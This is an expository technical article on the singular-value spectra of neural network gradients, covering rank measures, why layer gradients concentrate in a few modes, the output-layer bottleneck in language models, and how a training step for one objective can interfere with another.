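# Low-rank gradients and interference between training objectives in neural networks

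## What is a gradient's singular-value spectrum?

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that is higher when the network's output is worse. After the network processes an example, an algorithm computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. The gradient is the collection of these derivatives. Gradient descent moves each parameter slightly in the direction opposite to the sign of its derivative, then repeats the process with new examples.

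Most of a modern network's parameters are entries of weight matrices. A layer with an $m \times n$ weight matrix $W$ receives a vector $h$ and passes $Wh$ to the rest of the network. The loss has one derivative for each entry of $W$, so these derivatives form a matrix of the same shape, the gradient matrix $G$. The singular-value spectrum of $G$ measures whether a training step changes the layer mainly in one pattern or in hundreds at once, which is hard to see when the derivatives are written as a plain list.

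The difference matters because one network has to serve many purposes. A language model learns to predict text, then to follow instructions, then perhaps to solve mathematical problems or refuse dangerous requests, and each stage of training changes the same weight matrices. Interference occurs when a training step for one objective raises the loss of another. Forgetting occurs when interference accumulates over later training and the network gets worse at something it had learned earlier. A gradient that changes the weights in only a few directions might leave other abilities intact, or it might change the weights in exactly the directions those abilities depend on.

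### Modes, input directions and output directions

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple pieces:

$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

The $v_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the space of the layer's inputs, and the $u_i$ are the same kind of vectors in the space of its outputs. Each singular value $\sigma_i$ forms one singular mode with its input direction $v_i$ and output direction $u_i$. The spectrum is the sorted list of the $\sigma_i$.

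What a mode does in a layer becomes clear from a single step of gradient descent. With learning rate $\eta$, the new weight matrix is $W - \eta G$, and for an input $h$ the layer's output changes by

$$-\eta \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot h)\, u_i .$$

Each term takes the component of the input along $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and moves the output along $u_i$. A term has no effect on inputs perpendicular to its $v_i$, however large $\sigma_i$ is. If $\sigma_1$ is much larger than the other singular values, the step mainly changes the layer's response to inputs with a component along $v_1$, and it shifts all of those responses along $u_1$.

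For a single token (a word or piece of a word), the gradient of a linear layer is the outer product of the layer's input $h$ and the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output (*MSign*, 2026). One token therefore gives exactly one mode. The gradient for a training batch is the sum of thousands of these products, and its modes are blends of many tokens' inputs and output derivatives. In principle the sum can have modes in every available direction, but in practice a few tend to dominate.

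The square of a singular value, $\sigma_i^2$, is called the energy of its mode. A small change to the weights changes the loss by about the inner product of the gradient with that change. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by $-\eta G$, so the loss falls by about $\eta \sum_i \sigma_i^2$. A mode's share of the total energy, $\sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$, is therefore the fraction of the immediate improvement that comes from that mode.

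### Counting the directions that matter

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, and it is nearly useless for describing gradients. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, call it ill-posed because a tiny perturbation of the entries can change it. Rounding errors and sampling noise constantly perturb gradients, and Chen, Zhao and Wen (2026), in *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, note that a dense gradient almost always has full algebraic rank. Researchers who call gradients "low-rank" nearly always mean that the spectrum is concentrated, with most of the energy in a few modes, so "narrow" is a better word.

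An obvious fix is to count only the modes above some cutoff. Chen and colleagues track the number of leading modes that together hold a fixed fraction of the energy. This number is easy to interpret but sensitive to the fraction chosen. For example, if a matrix has singular values 9, 1, 1 and 1, their squares sum to 84, and the first mode alone holds over 95% of the energy, but reaching 99% needs all four.

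Smoother measures avoid the cutoff. The table gives the common ones, with their values for the spectrum (9, 1, 1, 1) and for a flat spectrum, (3, 3, 3, 3). In the formulas, $p_i = \sigma_i^2/\sum_j \sigma_j^2$ is each squared singular value's share of the sum of squares, and $q_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j \sigma_j$ is each singular value's share of the sum of singular values.

| Measure | Formula | (9, 1, 1, 1) | (3, 3, 3, 3) |
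|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of $\sigma_i > 0$ | 4 | 4 |
| Energy share of the top mode | $\sigma_1^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$ | 96.4% | 25% |
| Nuclear norm | $\sum_i \sigma_i$ | 12 | 12 |
| Stable rank | $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$ | 1.04 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum_i \sigma_i^2)^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^4$ | 1.07 | 4 |
| Effective rank, from the squares | $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$ | 1.21 | 4 |
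| Nuclear rank | $(\sum_i \sigma_i)^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$ | 1.71 | 4 |
| Effective rank, from the values | $\exp(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i)$ | 2.31 | 4 |

The nuclear norm is the only number in the table that measures the gradient's size. Doubling the gradient doubles its nuclear norm and leaves the other numbers unchanged. Both spectra have a nuclear norm of 12, even though one is concentrated and the other is flat. *MI-Distillation* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the nuclear norm for a gradient's magnitude and the effective rank for its concentration.

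Stable rank is the reciprocal of the top mode's energy share, so it depends on the rest of the spectrum only through the total energy. It changes little under small perturbations and never exceeds the exact rank. Ipsen and Saibaba give the example of a matrix whose singular values halve at each step (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on). Its stable rank never exceeds 4/3, however high its exact rank. They also show that stable rank breaks some rules that hold for exact rank. For example, deleting a column can raise it. If the (9, 1, 1, 1) spectrum belongs to a diagonal matrix, removing the column that contains the 9 raises the stable rank from 1.04 to 3, while the exact rank falls from 4 to 3. A slice of a layer's gradient can therefore have a higher stable rank than the whole gradient.

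The participation ratio depends on the whole spectrum. As *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains, the ratio equals the number of nonzero modes when those modes are all equal, and it falls smoothly towards the next lower whole number as one of them shrinks. The effective rank has the same property but is computed from Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a set of shares is spread. Exponentiating the entropy converts it to a count.

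*An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) derives the stable rank, the participation ratio and the squares-based entropy count from a single family, the Rényi entropies, applied to the energy shares $p_i$. The three measures differ in how heavily they weight the largest share, and heavier weighting gives a lower count. In the table, the stable rank is 1.04, the participation ratio 1.07 and the entropy count 1.21. The measures will usually agree about whether a gradient is narrow.

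### Two definitions of effective rank

The larger gap is between the two entropy definitions of effective rank. For singular values (9, 1, 1, 1), the shares computed from the values themselves are 75% for the top mode and 8.3% for each of the others. Their entropy is 0.837, and its exponential gives an effective rank of 2.31. Squaring the values first raises the top share to 96.4% and lowers the others to 1.2% each, which reduces the entropy to 0.193 and the effective rank to 1.21.

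Researchers compute effective rank from either the singular values or their squares. Roy and Vetterli introduced the measure in *The Effective Rank* (2007), using the singular values themselves. They proved that it lies between 1 and the exact rank, and that it equals the exact rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Li, Li and colleagues applied this version to the gradients of attention layers in language models in *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025). Chen and colleagues also studied gradients in language models, but used the squares.

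No fixed factor converts effective rank computed from the singular values into effective rank computed from their squares, and the two measures can even rank matrices in opposite orders. A matrix with singular values (9, 1, 1, 1) has a higher effective rank than one with nonzero singular values (2, 1) when the values are used (2.31 against 1.89), but a lower one when the squares are used (1.21 against 1.65). This is because the version based on values gives much more weight to a long tail of small singular values. One study may therefore report a broad gradient and another a narrow one even when the matrix is the same.

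Both choices are valid, and which one suits a problem depends partly on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The squares suit plain gradient descent because each mode's contribution to the immediate fall in the loss is proportional to $\sigma_i^2$. The optimizer Muon essentially keeps the gradient's input and output directions but sets all the singular values equal before taking the step, which makes each mode's contribution proportional to $\sigma_i$ instead. In the example, the top mode supplies 96.4% of the fall in the loss under gradient descent and 75% under a step with equal singular values.

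The nuclear rank comes from comparing the guaranteed improvements for the two kinds of step. In *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025) find that the equalised step has the better guarantee when the nuclear rank of the gradient is at least the stable rank of the activations entering the layer. A gradient with spectrum (9, 1, 1, 1) has a nuclear rank of about 1.71, so it would meet that condition only if the activations were also very concentrated, with a stable rank no higher than that.

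Studies also calculate effective rank differently, which makes their results harder to compare. To save time, Chen and colleagues compute only the leading modes, with a target of a few tens, and normalise the shares over those. The effective rank they find therefore cannot exceed the number of modes they compute. Li and colleagues use the full spectrum. For Qwen2.5-7B on the WizardLM instruction data, they report layer averages between about 12 and 180, depending on the quality of the examples and the type of projection. Most of that range is too high to measure with only a few tens of modes. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) uses the singular values and adds up the effective ranks of four weight blocks, so its minimum is 4, compared with 1 for a single matrix. Trends within one study are still meaningful despite these differences, but absolute numbers from different studies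 are not directly comparable.

### Three matrices that share a name

Papers also use "the gradient spectrum" for three different objects, and confusing them does more damage than confusing the formulas.

The gradient matrix described so far is for one layer at one training step. Its modes connect input directions to output directions, so it can show which inputs the step affects and how the layer's responses to them change. It has no information about other layers or about whether the next step will change this layer in the same way.

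Researchers also compute the spectrum of a stack of gradients. They flatten each gradient into one long row, often covering the whole network, and stack the rows from many examples, steps or objectives. The singular values of the stack measure how closely those gradients align. Flattening removes the distinction between a layer's inputs and outputs, so the stack's spectrum doesn't show whether any single gradient has low rank. For example, if a layer's gradient is the 4 × 4 identity matrix at ten consecutive steps, each gradient has a flat spectrum and rank 4, but the stack has ten identical rows and rank 1. Conversely, if the gradient at step $t$ is zero except for a 1 in the $t$-th place on the diagonal, each gradient has rank 1, but after four steps the stack has a flat spectrum and rank 4.

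The singular values of a stack also depend on the lengths of its rows. For example, a thousand gradients, all perpendicular to one another, might have lengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on as training settles down. The singular values of the stack are those lengths, and its stable rank is 1.64, which looks like extreme concentration. If every row is scaled to the same length, all thousand singular values are equal. A concentrated stack is therefore evidence of shared directions only if it remains concentrated after a check of this kind.

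Papers do not always make clear which matrix they measured. *Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) reports an "effective gradient rank" for two training methods, along with the similarity of gradients between steps, but gives neither a formula for the rank nor the matrix it applies to. The paper's argument concerns whether gradients keep their direction over training, which would fit a stack of gradients from different steps, but the figures could also come from individual layers. Any apparent contradiction with the layer-wise results of Chen and colleagues may therefore only reflect a difference in what was measured.

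The remaining object is a kernel or curvature matrix. A kernel matrix has one row and one column per example, and each entry is the inner product of two examples' gradients (in the best-known version, gradients of the network's output instead of its loss). The kernel is therefore the stack multiplied by its own transpose. *MLoRA* (2026) states that the positive eigenvalues of such a product are the squares of the original matrix's nonzero singular values, so the kernel has the same information about concentration as the stack, but in squared form. A stack with singular values (9, 1, 1, 1) yields a kernel with eigenvalues (81, 1, 1, 1), and the values-based formula gives an effective rank of 2.31 for the stack and 1.21 for the kernel. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) treats the two calculations as separate extensions of the same index.

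*Sven* (2026) computes the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives over a fixed set of probe examples, at checkpoints from training runs with four optimizers. Almost all of its singular values typically exceed $10^{-12}$ of the largest, so counting the values above that threshold gives a rank near the maximum. The effective rank, computed from the values themselves, is far smaller. Over training, it rises on synthetic tasks and falls on two tasks with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. These changes indicate how the whole problem narrows or broadens, but not how many input directions of a particular layer a training step affects.

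Curvature, given by the loss's second derivatives, describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. A simplified model from Davis and Drusvyatskiy separates the two. Let $A$ hold the activations that enter a layer for $n$ examples, let $Y$ hold the desired outputs, and let the loss be the squared error $\|WA - Y\|_F^2 / 2n$. The gradient matrix is $(WA - Y)A^{\top}/n$. If the weights move by $U$, the curvature adds $\|UA\|_F^2/2n$ to the loss. The gradient depends on the current errors, so once the layer fits its targets perfectly, all the gradient's singular values are zero. The curvature term depends on the activations but not the errors, so for a given $U$ it is the same before and after learning. Once the network has mastered an ability, the curvature therefore determines how much a given weight update from another objective will harm that ability, but not which direction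 the update will take.

### A spectrum without directions

All the measures in the table use the singular values and discard the directions, which limits their use for studying interference. Roy and Vetterli prove that rotating a matrix leaves its effective rank unchanged. The same holds for the other measures, because rotation does not alter singular values.

Suppose that two training steps both have the spectrum (9, 1, 1, 1). The first step's main input direction lies along activations that the network needs for arithmetic, while the second's lies along activations that never occur in arithmetic problems. Both steps have a stable rank of 1.04, and any other quantity computed from the spectrum is also the same for both, but only the first can do much to arithmetic through this layer. Predicting interference therefore requires a separate measurement of the alignment of directions, which is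 how closely the main directions of one gradient match those of another gradient or those that an existing ability uses. Concentration may still matter, since it determines how much of a step lies along its main directions, but whether it predicts damage in real networks is an empirical question.

### The training methods under comparison

Most of the evidence comes from language models that are being trained further after their initial training on large amounts of text. A few methods recur at this stage.

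Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts with reference answers. Its loss is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to each token of the reference answer, so a training step raises the probability of that answer's text.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes answers and an automatic checker scores them, typically 1 for a correct final result and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the expected reward, often with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

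Chen and colleagues' main RLVR algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. The gradient makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely, so it sums terms of opposite sign.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Sehanobish and Lovering describe it as recasting learning from human feedback as a classification problem. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured relative to the one a frozen copy of the starting model assigns.

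## Why are neural network gradients close to low-rank?

Each token in a batch contributes a rank-one matrix to a layer's gradient. The sum of these matrices is close to low-rank when they are similar, and both the data and the architecture tend to make them similar.

### One outer product per token

In a layer that computes $z = Wh$, increasing the entry $W_{ij}$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ changes $z_i$ by $\epsilon h_j$ and does not change the other outputs. If $\delta_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_i$, the derivative with respect to $W_{ij}$ is therefore $\delta_i h_j$, and the gradient matrix is $\delta h^{\top}$. The vector $\delta$ is the backpropagated error, which the training algorithm computes by working back from the loss through the layers. Every row of $\delta h^{\top}$ is a multiple of $h^{\top}$, so the matrix has rank one.

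The layer applies the same $W$ to every token, so the contributions of all $n$ tokens add up:

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \delta_t h_t^{\top} = \Delta^{\top} H,$$

where the rows of $H$ are the inputs and the rows of $\Delta$ are the errors. A sum of $n$ rank-one matrices has rank at most $n$. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, prove this for language models and add that the rank drops below $n$ when some of the inputs or errors are linear combinations of the others. *Low-Rank Learning by Design* (2024) gives the sharper limit: the rank of $G$ cannot exceed the rank of $H$ or the rank of $\Delta$, whichever is smaller.

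In an image classifier with fully connected layers, $n$ is the number of images in the batch. In a language model, it is the total number of token positions in the batch. *DAGER* (2024) applies the bound to the query, key and value matrices of attention layers, whose gradients cannot have full rank if the batch has fewer tokens than the layer has dimensions. For example, a batch of ten 20-token sentences gives a gradient of rank at most 200, even in a layer 4,096 units wide.

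The rank can be even lower in the case Katz and colleagues consider, where a model trains on a single prompt and the loss depends only on the prediction after the last token. The gradient in the transformer's last layer then has rank one, because the outputs at earlier positions don't affect that prediction and their errors are zero. In lower layers, earlier positions also have nonzero errors, because attention carries information from them to the last position.

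The bound doesn't limit the rank in ordinary pretraining, because batches often hold a million tokens while most layers are only a few thousand units wide. Even so, much of the gradient is concentrated in a few directions. *No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) computed the gradient spectra of individual weight matrices in two Pythia language models, with 160 million and 1 billion parameters. Between a few and about 20 modes held half of the energy. The remaining modes formed a long, smooth tail with no gap, so even the 128 largest modes held only 46–68% of the sum of the singular values. Similarities between the tokens can explain this shape.

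### Correlated inputs and errors

Write each input as the batch average plus a deviation, $h_t = \bar h + h'_t$, and each error as $\delta_t = \bar\delta + \delta'_t$. The deviations sum to zero, so the cross terms vanish and

$$G = n\,\bar\delta\,\bar h^{\top} + \sum_{t} \delta'_t h_t'^{\top}.$$

The first term has rank one and grows in proportion to $n$. If the deviations of inputs and errors are unrelated, the terms of the second sum partly cancel, and its size grows only as $\sqrt n$. Suppose a batch has 10,000 tokens, the deviations have a typical length of 1, the average input has length 0.5 and the average error has length 0.1. The first term then has a singular value of $10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 500$, while the second sum has a total size of about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, spread over many modes. The first term's single mode therefore holds about 96% of the energy ($500^2$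 out of $500^2 + 100^2$), although the average error is only a tenth as long as a typical deviation. The same arithmetic applies to any large group of tokens with similar inputs and similar errors, so a few such groups produce a few large modes.

Inputs have a common component partly because of the activation function, the nonlinear step between weight matrices. The widely used ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so its average output is well above zero. When the numbers entering a ReLU follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the square of the average output is $1/\pi$, or about 32%, of the average squared output. All the vectors that enter the next weight matrix then have a sizeable component in the same direction. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) finds that in networks with one weight matrix per block, this component builds up from block to block until the network's internal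 vectors nearly all point the same way. The second matrix in a standard transformer's feedforward block prevents this build-up.

Errors lose directions as they pass backward through the network. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the error by the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors, and ReLU removes further directions by zeroing the derivative for inactive units. Everett measured the effective rank, computed from the singular values themselves, of the Jacobian through up to 48 feedforward blocks. In networks without skip connections, the effective rank collapsed with depth. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, restored part of the rank at each block because they pass the error back unchanged.

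These measurements come from untrained networks without attention, and each Jacobian belongs to a single input. They show that each token's error can reach the lower layers through only a limited set of directions, but not that different tokens share those directions. Some overlap is likely because every token's error passes through the same weight matrices. Errors can also overlap from the start. Katz and colleagues show that the error leaving the output layer is a weighted sum of token embeddings (the vectors that represent vocabulary items), dominated by the embedding of the correct next token. Errors with the same correct next token therefore start in roughly the same direction, which happens often when that token is a frequent word. Other loss functions weight these errors differently, which can change the spectrum even for the same text.

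### The two large terms in a two-layer network

For a network with two layers, theory can identify the main modes. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, analyse

$$f(x) = \gamma\, a^{\top}\sigma(Wx),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function, $a$ is a vector of random signs and $\gamma$ sets the scale of the output. Their data have one unusually strong direction. Each input is $x_i = b_i + \zeta z_i q$, where $b_i$ is the "bulk" (ordinary random variation in all directions), $q$ is a fixed unit vector, $z_i$ is a random number and $\zeta$ is the size of this "spike". Let $r_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output on example $i$. For squared error, $r_i$ is the prediction minus the target, and the paper calls it the residue. Up to regularisation, the gradient of $W$ is

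$$G = \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_i r_i\,\bigl(a \circ \sigma'(Wx_i)\bigr)\,x_i^{\top},$$

where $\circ$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. This is again a sum of errors times inputs.

The slope $\sigma'$ of each hidden unit has an average value over the data, $\mu_j$ for unit $j$, and a part that fluctuates from example to example. Each input also has a bulk part and a spike part. Multiplying these out splits the gradient into four pieces:

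| | Bulk part of the inputs | Spike part of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Average slope** | $S_1$, rank one: input direction $\sum_i r_i b_i$, output direction $a \circ \mu$ | $S_{12}$, rank one: input direction $q$, output direction $a \circ \mu$ |
| **Fluctuating slope** | Remainder, spread over many modes | $S_2$, rank one: input direction $q$, output direction set by the errors and slopes |

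$S_1$ has rank one because, with a single output and average slopes, every example's error is a multiple of the same vector, $a \circ \mu$. The input direction of $S_1$ is the sum of the bulk inputs weighted by the network's current mistakes. $S_2$ has rank one because all its inputs lie along $q$, even though the errors differ. The interpolating term $S_{12}$ has the output direction of $S_1$ and the input direction of $S_2$, so it never raises the total rank above two.

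The size of the spike determines which terms dominate. Sonthalia and colleagues write this size as $\zeta = n^{\nu}$ for $n$ examples. Below $\nu = 1/4$, the gradient is close to rank one and consists of $S_1$ and $S_{12}$. Between $1/4$ and $1/2$, it is close to rank two. From $1/2$ upwards, it is close to rank one again, but with $q$ as its input direction, whatever the targets are. In their simulations, which use 750 examples, the boundaries correspond to spikes about 5 and 27 times as large as the strongest bulk direction. The theorems hold in the limit of very large networks and datasets, under further conditions on the weights and errors, so the boundaries are only approximate for real networks.

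The relative sizes of the terms depend on the activation function. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, so it fluctuates much more than the slope of a smooth function. This makes $S_2$ and the remainder larger, so $S_1$ is relatively small. In simulations, $S_1$ was much more prominent with smooth activations such as Softplus and Swish.

The output scale $\gamma$ mainly affects how the gradient's main input direction changes during training. With $\gamma$ proportional to $1/m$ for $m$ hidden units ("mean-field" scaling), the initial outputs are close to zero, so the residues nearly equal the targets up to sign, and the direction stays stable. With $\gamma$ proportional to $1/\sqrt m$ ("neural tangent kernel" scaling), the initial outputs are larger, the residues differ from the targets, and the direction turns as the errors change. However, in one mean-field simulation with a medium-sized spike,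 the gradient shifted from the residue direction to the data spike partway through training. The training loss fell smoothly, so the shift was not visible in the loss.

Regularisers, which modify training to discourage overfitting, have separate effects:

- Weight decay adds a multiple of $W$ to the gradient. A little of it suppresses neither term, while a large amount swamps both.
- Random noise added to the inputs strengthens the bulk, which favours $S_1$ over $S_2$.
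- A penalty on the output's sensitivity to the weights suppresses $S_1$ and adds a new term along $q$.

Sonthalia and colleagues checked these predictions on images. For MNIST, they estimated $\nu \approx 0.78$, and the data direction dominated the gradient until they added strong noise. For features that a pretrained network extracted from CIFAR-10 photographs, they estimated $\nu \approx 0.36$, and the residue term dominated until they applied a very strong sensitivity penalty.

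A gradient can therefore be close to low-rank because of the task, which enters through the errors, or because of a strong direction in the data that any task on the same inputs would share. The spectrum alone does not distinguish these two cases. The theory also covers only networks with one output. With $k$ outputs, the same calculation allows the $S_1$ term to have rank up to $k$. This bound is small for classifying images into ten classes but large for a language model, which has one output for every token in its vocabulary.

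### The output layer of a language model

The last matrix of a language model turns a hidden state of $D$ numbers into $V$ scores, called logits, one for each vocabulary item. $V$ is usually far larger than $D$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at one position is the vector of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the token that came next. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) studies the matrix of these vectors, with one row per context, which is the output layer's error matrix $\Delta$ in the notation above.

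The logit gradient matrix has high rank. Suppose that many different tokens each appear as the only observed continuation of some context. The row for each such context is negative at the observed token and positive everywhere else. Because the negative entries fall in different columns, the rows are almost all linearly independent, and Godey and Artzi prove that the rank approaches the vocabulary size $V$ when these tokens cover most of the vocabulary. The matrix's energy is spread unevenly across its components. In Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 components captured 70% of the logit gradient, but capturing 99.9% took up to 30,000 components in a batch of 500,000 tokens.

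The error passes back through the output matrix to reach the rest of the network, and this step reduces it to $D$ numbers per position. The error matrix that reaches the hidden states therefore has rank at most $D$, whatever its rank at the logits. A more elaborate output layer would not raise this limit, because any function of $D$ numbers has a Jacobian of rank at most $D$.

Godey and Artzi measured how much of the logit gradient lies in directions that the output matrix maps to zero. Across the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families, this part had 95–99% of the gradient's norm. The lost and surviving parts are orthogonal, so their squared norms add up to the squared norm of the whole gradient. The surviving part therefore has about 14–31% of the original norm, or 2–10% of the energy (squared norm). This fits the reported cosine similarities of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between the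 logit gradient and its surviving part. An output matrix aligned with the gradient's main components could pass on much more, but the trained matrices evidently are not aligned this way.

To test whether the loss matters, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with the same transformer but output layers of rank 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model needed about one-sixteenth as much data to reach the final loss of the lowest-rank model. A low-rank output layer also restricts which predictions a model can express, so this comparison mixes two effects. To separate them, they invented a language in which every text repeats a single symbol. A model with $D = 576$ can represent this language for any vocabulary size, but training became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with 131,072 symbols no learning rate they tried worked properly.

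The bottleneck reduces a broad error at the logits to one with at most $D$ dimensions in the hidden layers. But a typical hidden weight matrix has $D$ rows or columns, so its gradient's rank couldn't exceed $D$ even without the bottleneck. The bottleneck also doesn't explain why about 20 modes hold half the energy in those layers. That concentration has to come from correlations among the inputs and errors.

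### Gradients and the steepest directions

A separate line of research compares the gradient with the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the network's weights. The loss curves most sharply along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. In classifiers, the Hessian has about as many unusually large eigenvalues as there are classes.

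Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, 2018) measured how much of the gradient lies in the space spanned by these top eigenvectors during training. They trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and also the larger ResNet-18. The fraction of the gradient's squared norm in the top subspace started low and quickly rose to nearly 1, and the subspace changed little after an early period. The subspace had ten dimensions when the data had ten classes. When they relabelled the MNIST digits as odd or even, only two large eigenvalues remained.

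The "tiny subspace" that Gur-Ari and colleagues described in 2018 concerns the whole network's gradient, flattened into one vector. That vector can lie in a ten-dimensional subspace whatever the ranks of the individual gradient matrices, so the result does not imply that those matrices are low-rank. Thomas describes the few large modes in Pythia's weight matrices as consistent with the 2018 result, but a similar number of directions is not evidence that the directions are the same.

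The finding suggested that learning happens in the tiny subspace. A small step immediately lowers the loss in proportion to the gradient's energy, so a step that uses only the part of the gradient in the top subspace should lower the loss almost as much as a full step. Gur-Ari and colleagues noted that such steps might change the later course of training, and left the test to future work.

### Training inside and outside the top subspace

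Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) ran that test in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch, until more than 95% of the gradient's norm lay in the top subspace. They then continued training with either only the part of each update inside the top subspace or only the part outside it, recomputing the subspace at every step.

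When updates were restricted to the top subspace, training stalled, and over long runs the loss rose slowly. When the part of each update inside that subspace was removed instead, the loss fell as fast as with ordinary SGD, although the updates had lost most of their length. The result held for a fully connected network on MNIST, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a transformer that classified the sentiment of sentences. The convolutional network's training accuracy was only about 53% when the restriction began, so it did not stall because it had finished learning.

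The explanation that Song and colleagues propose is a loss shaped like a long valley, with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downwards. They illustrate it with two weights and the loss

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac12\,(1000x^2 + y^2).$$

At the point $(0.01, 0.5)$ the gradient is $(10, 0.5)$, so 99.9% of its norm is in the steep $x$ direction. But $x$ contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while $y$ contributes 0.125, so most of the remaining reduction in loss is in the $y$ direction, where the gradient is small.

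Noise keeps the $x$ component of the gradient from dying out. In the example, SGD picks at random between two versions of the loss, $L + 100xy$ and $L - 100xy$. With a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, each step removes a tenth of $x$ and then adds or subtracts $0.01y$. At $y = 0.5$, these random pushes of 0.005 keep $x$ at a typical size of about 0.01, which is enough to dominate the gradient at every step. A step inside the top subspace moves the weights back towards $x = 0$ without changing $y$, and the next batch pushes them away again.

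Real networks behaved the same way. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to gradient descent on the full dataset with a small learning rate, the share of the gradient in the top subspace dropped almost immediately from near 1 to near 0. It returned when they switched back. Yet the two methods took the weights along nearly the same path, so two runs can learn almost the same thing with very different shares of their gradients in the top subspace. The shares differ because noise in SGD moves the weights to places where the full-dataset gradient is steep. The difference is not just error in estimating the gradient from a small batch, since the shares were calculated from the full-dataset gradient at the points that training visits.

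Large learning rates have a similar effect without noise, because the weights bounce from one wall of the valley to the other. Training inside the top subspace failed in that case too, and with every optimizer Song and colleagues tried. Momentum and Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step, take larger steps along the valley floor relative to the gradient there, which may be part of why they train faster.

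Later work supports the result. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for quadratic losses whose steep and flat directions differ enough in curvature, there is a range of learning rates at which steps in the steep directions raise the expected loss while steps in the flat directions lower it. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) finds the same stall when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average them. *DOME* (2025) goes further and treats the steep directions as a "nuisance subspace" for an optimizer to filter.

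The steep component of the gradient does contribute to training. Song and colleagues removed it only after ordinary SGD had brought the weights close to the valley floor. At the start of their two-weight example, at $(1, 1)$, the steep direction accounts for 500 of the total loss of 500.5, so nearly all the early improvement comes from moving in that direction. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) tested training without the steep directions from the first step. Small networks trained this way often matched the accuracy of SGD, but at larger learning rates the loss frequently diverged early on. The steep component probably also keeps the weights from climbing the valley walls.

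The largest directions can account for much of the early fall in the loss, but afterward they mostly undo displacements that noise or large steps keep reintroducing. Lasting progress comes from a part of the gradient that is small at any one step but keeps pointing the same way. The direct evidence for this comes from Hessian eigenvectors in small networks, and none of these experiments removed the top singular modes of a language model's weight gradients. Thomas does provide a hint that small singular modes matter too. Averaging gradients over $N$ batches should shrink pure noise in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$, but the tail of Pythia's spectrum shrank only as about $N^{-1/4}$, so much of it is signal. A mode's energy share measures its part in the immediate improvement. It can therefore be a very poor guide to how much the mode contributes to the lasting change in the weights, which is the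 change that matters for another objective.

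## When does a training step for one objective damage another?

A gradient descent step on objective A also changes the loss of any objective B that relies on the same weights. Whether B's loss rises depends on its slope and curvature along A's step.

### Slope and curvature

Let $G_A$ and $G_B$ be the two objectives' gradients for one weight matrix $W$. After the step to $W - \eta G_A$, B's loss has changed by approximately

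$$-\eta\,\langle G_A, G_B\rangle \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\langle G_A, H_B[G_A]\rangle .$$

The inner product $\langle G_A, G_B\rangle$ multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds the results. $H_B$ is the Hessian of B's loss, and $H_B[G_A]$ is the rate at which B's gradient changes as the weights move along $G_A$. For a whole network, the first-order term is a sum over the weight matrices, while the second-order term also includes interactions between different matrices.

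If the inner product is positive, the gradients agree, and a short enough step lowers both losses. If it is negative, they conflict, and even a tiny step raises B's loss. Where B's loss curves upwards along the step, the second-order term is positive and grows with the square of the learning rate, so a long step can raise B's loss even when the gradients agree.

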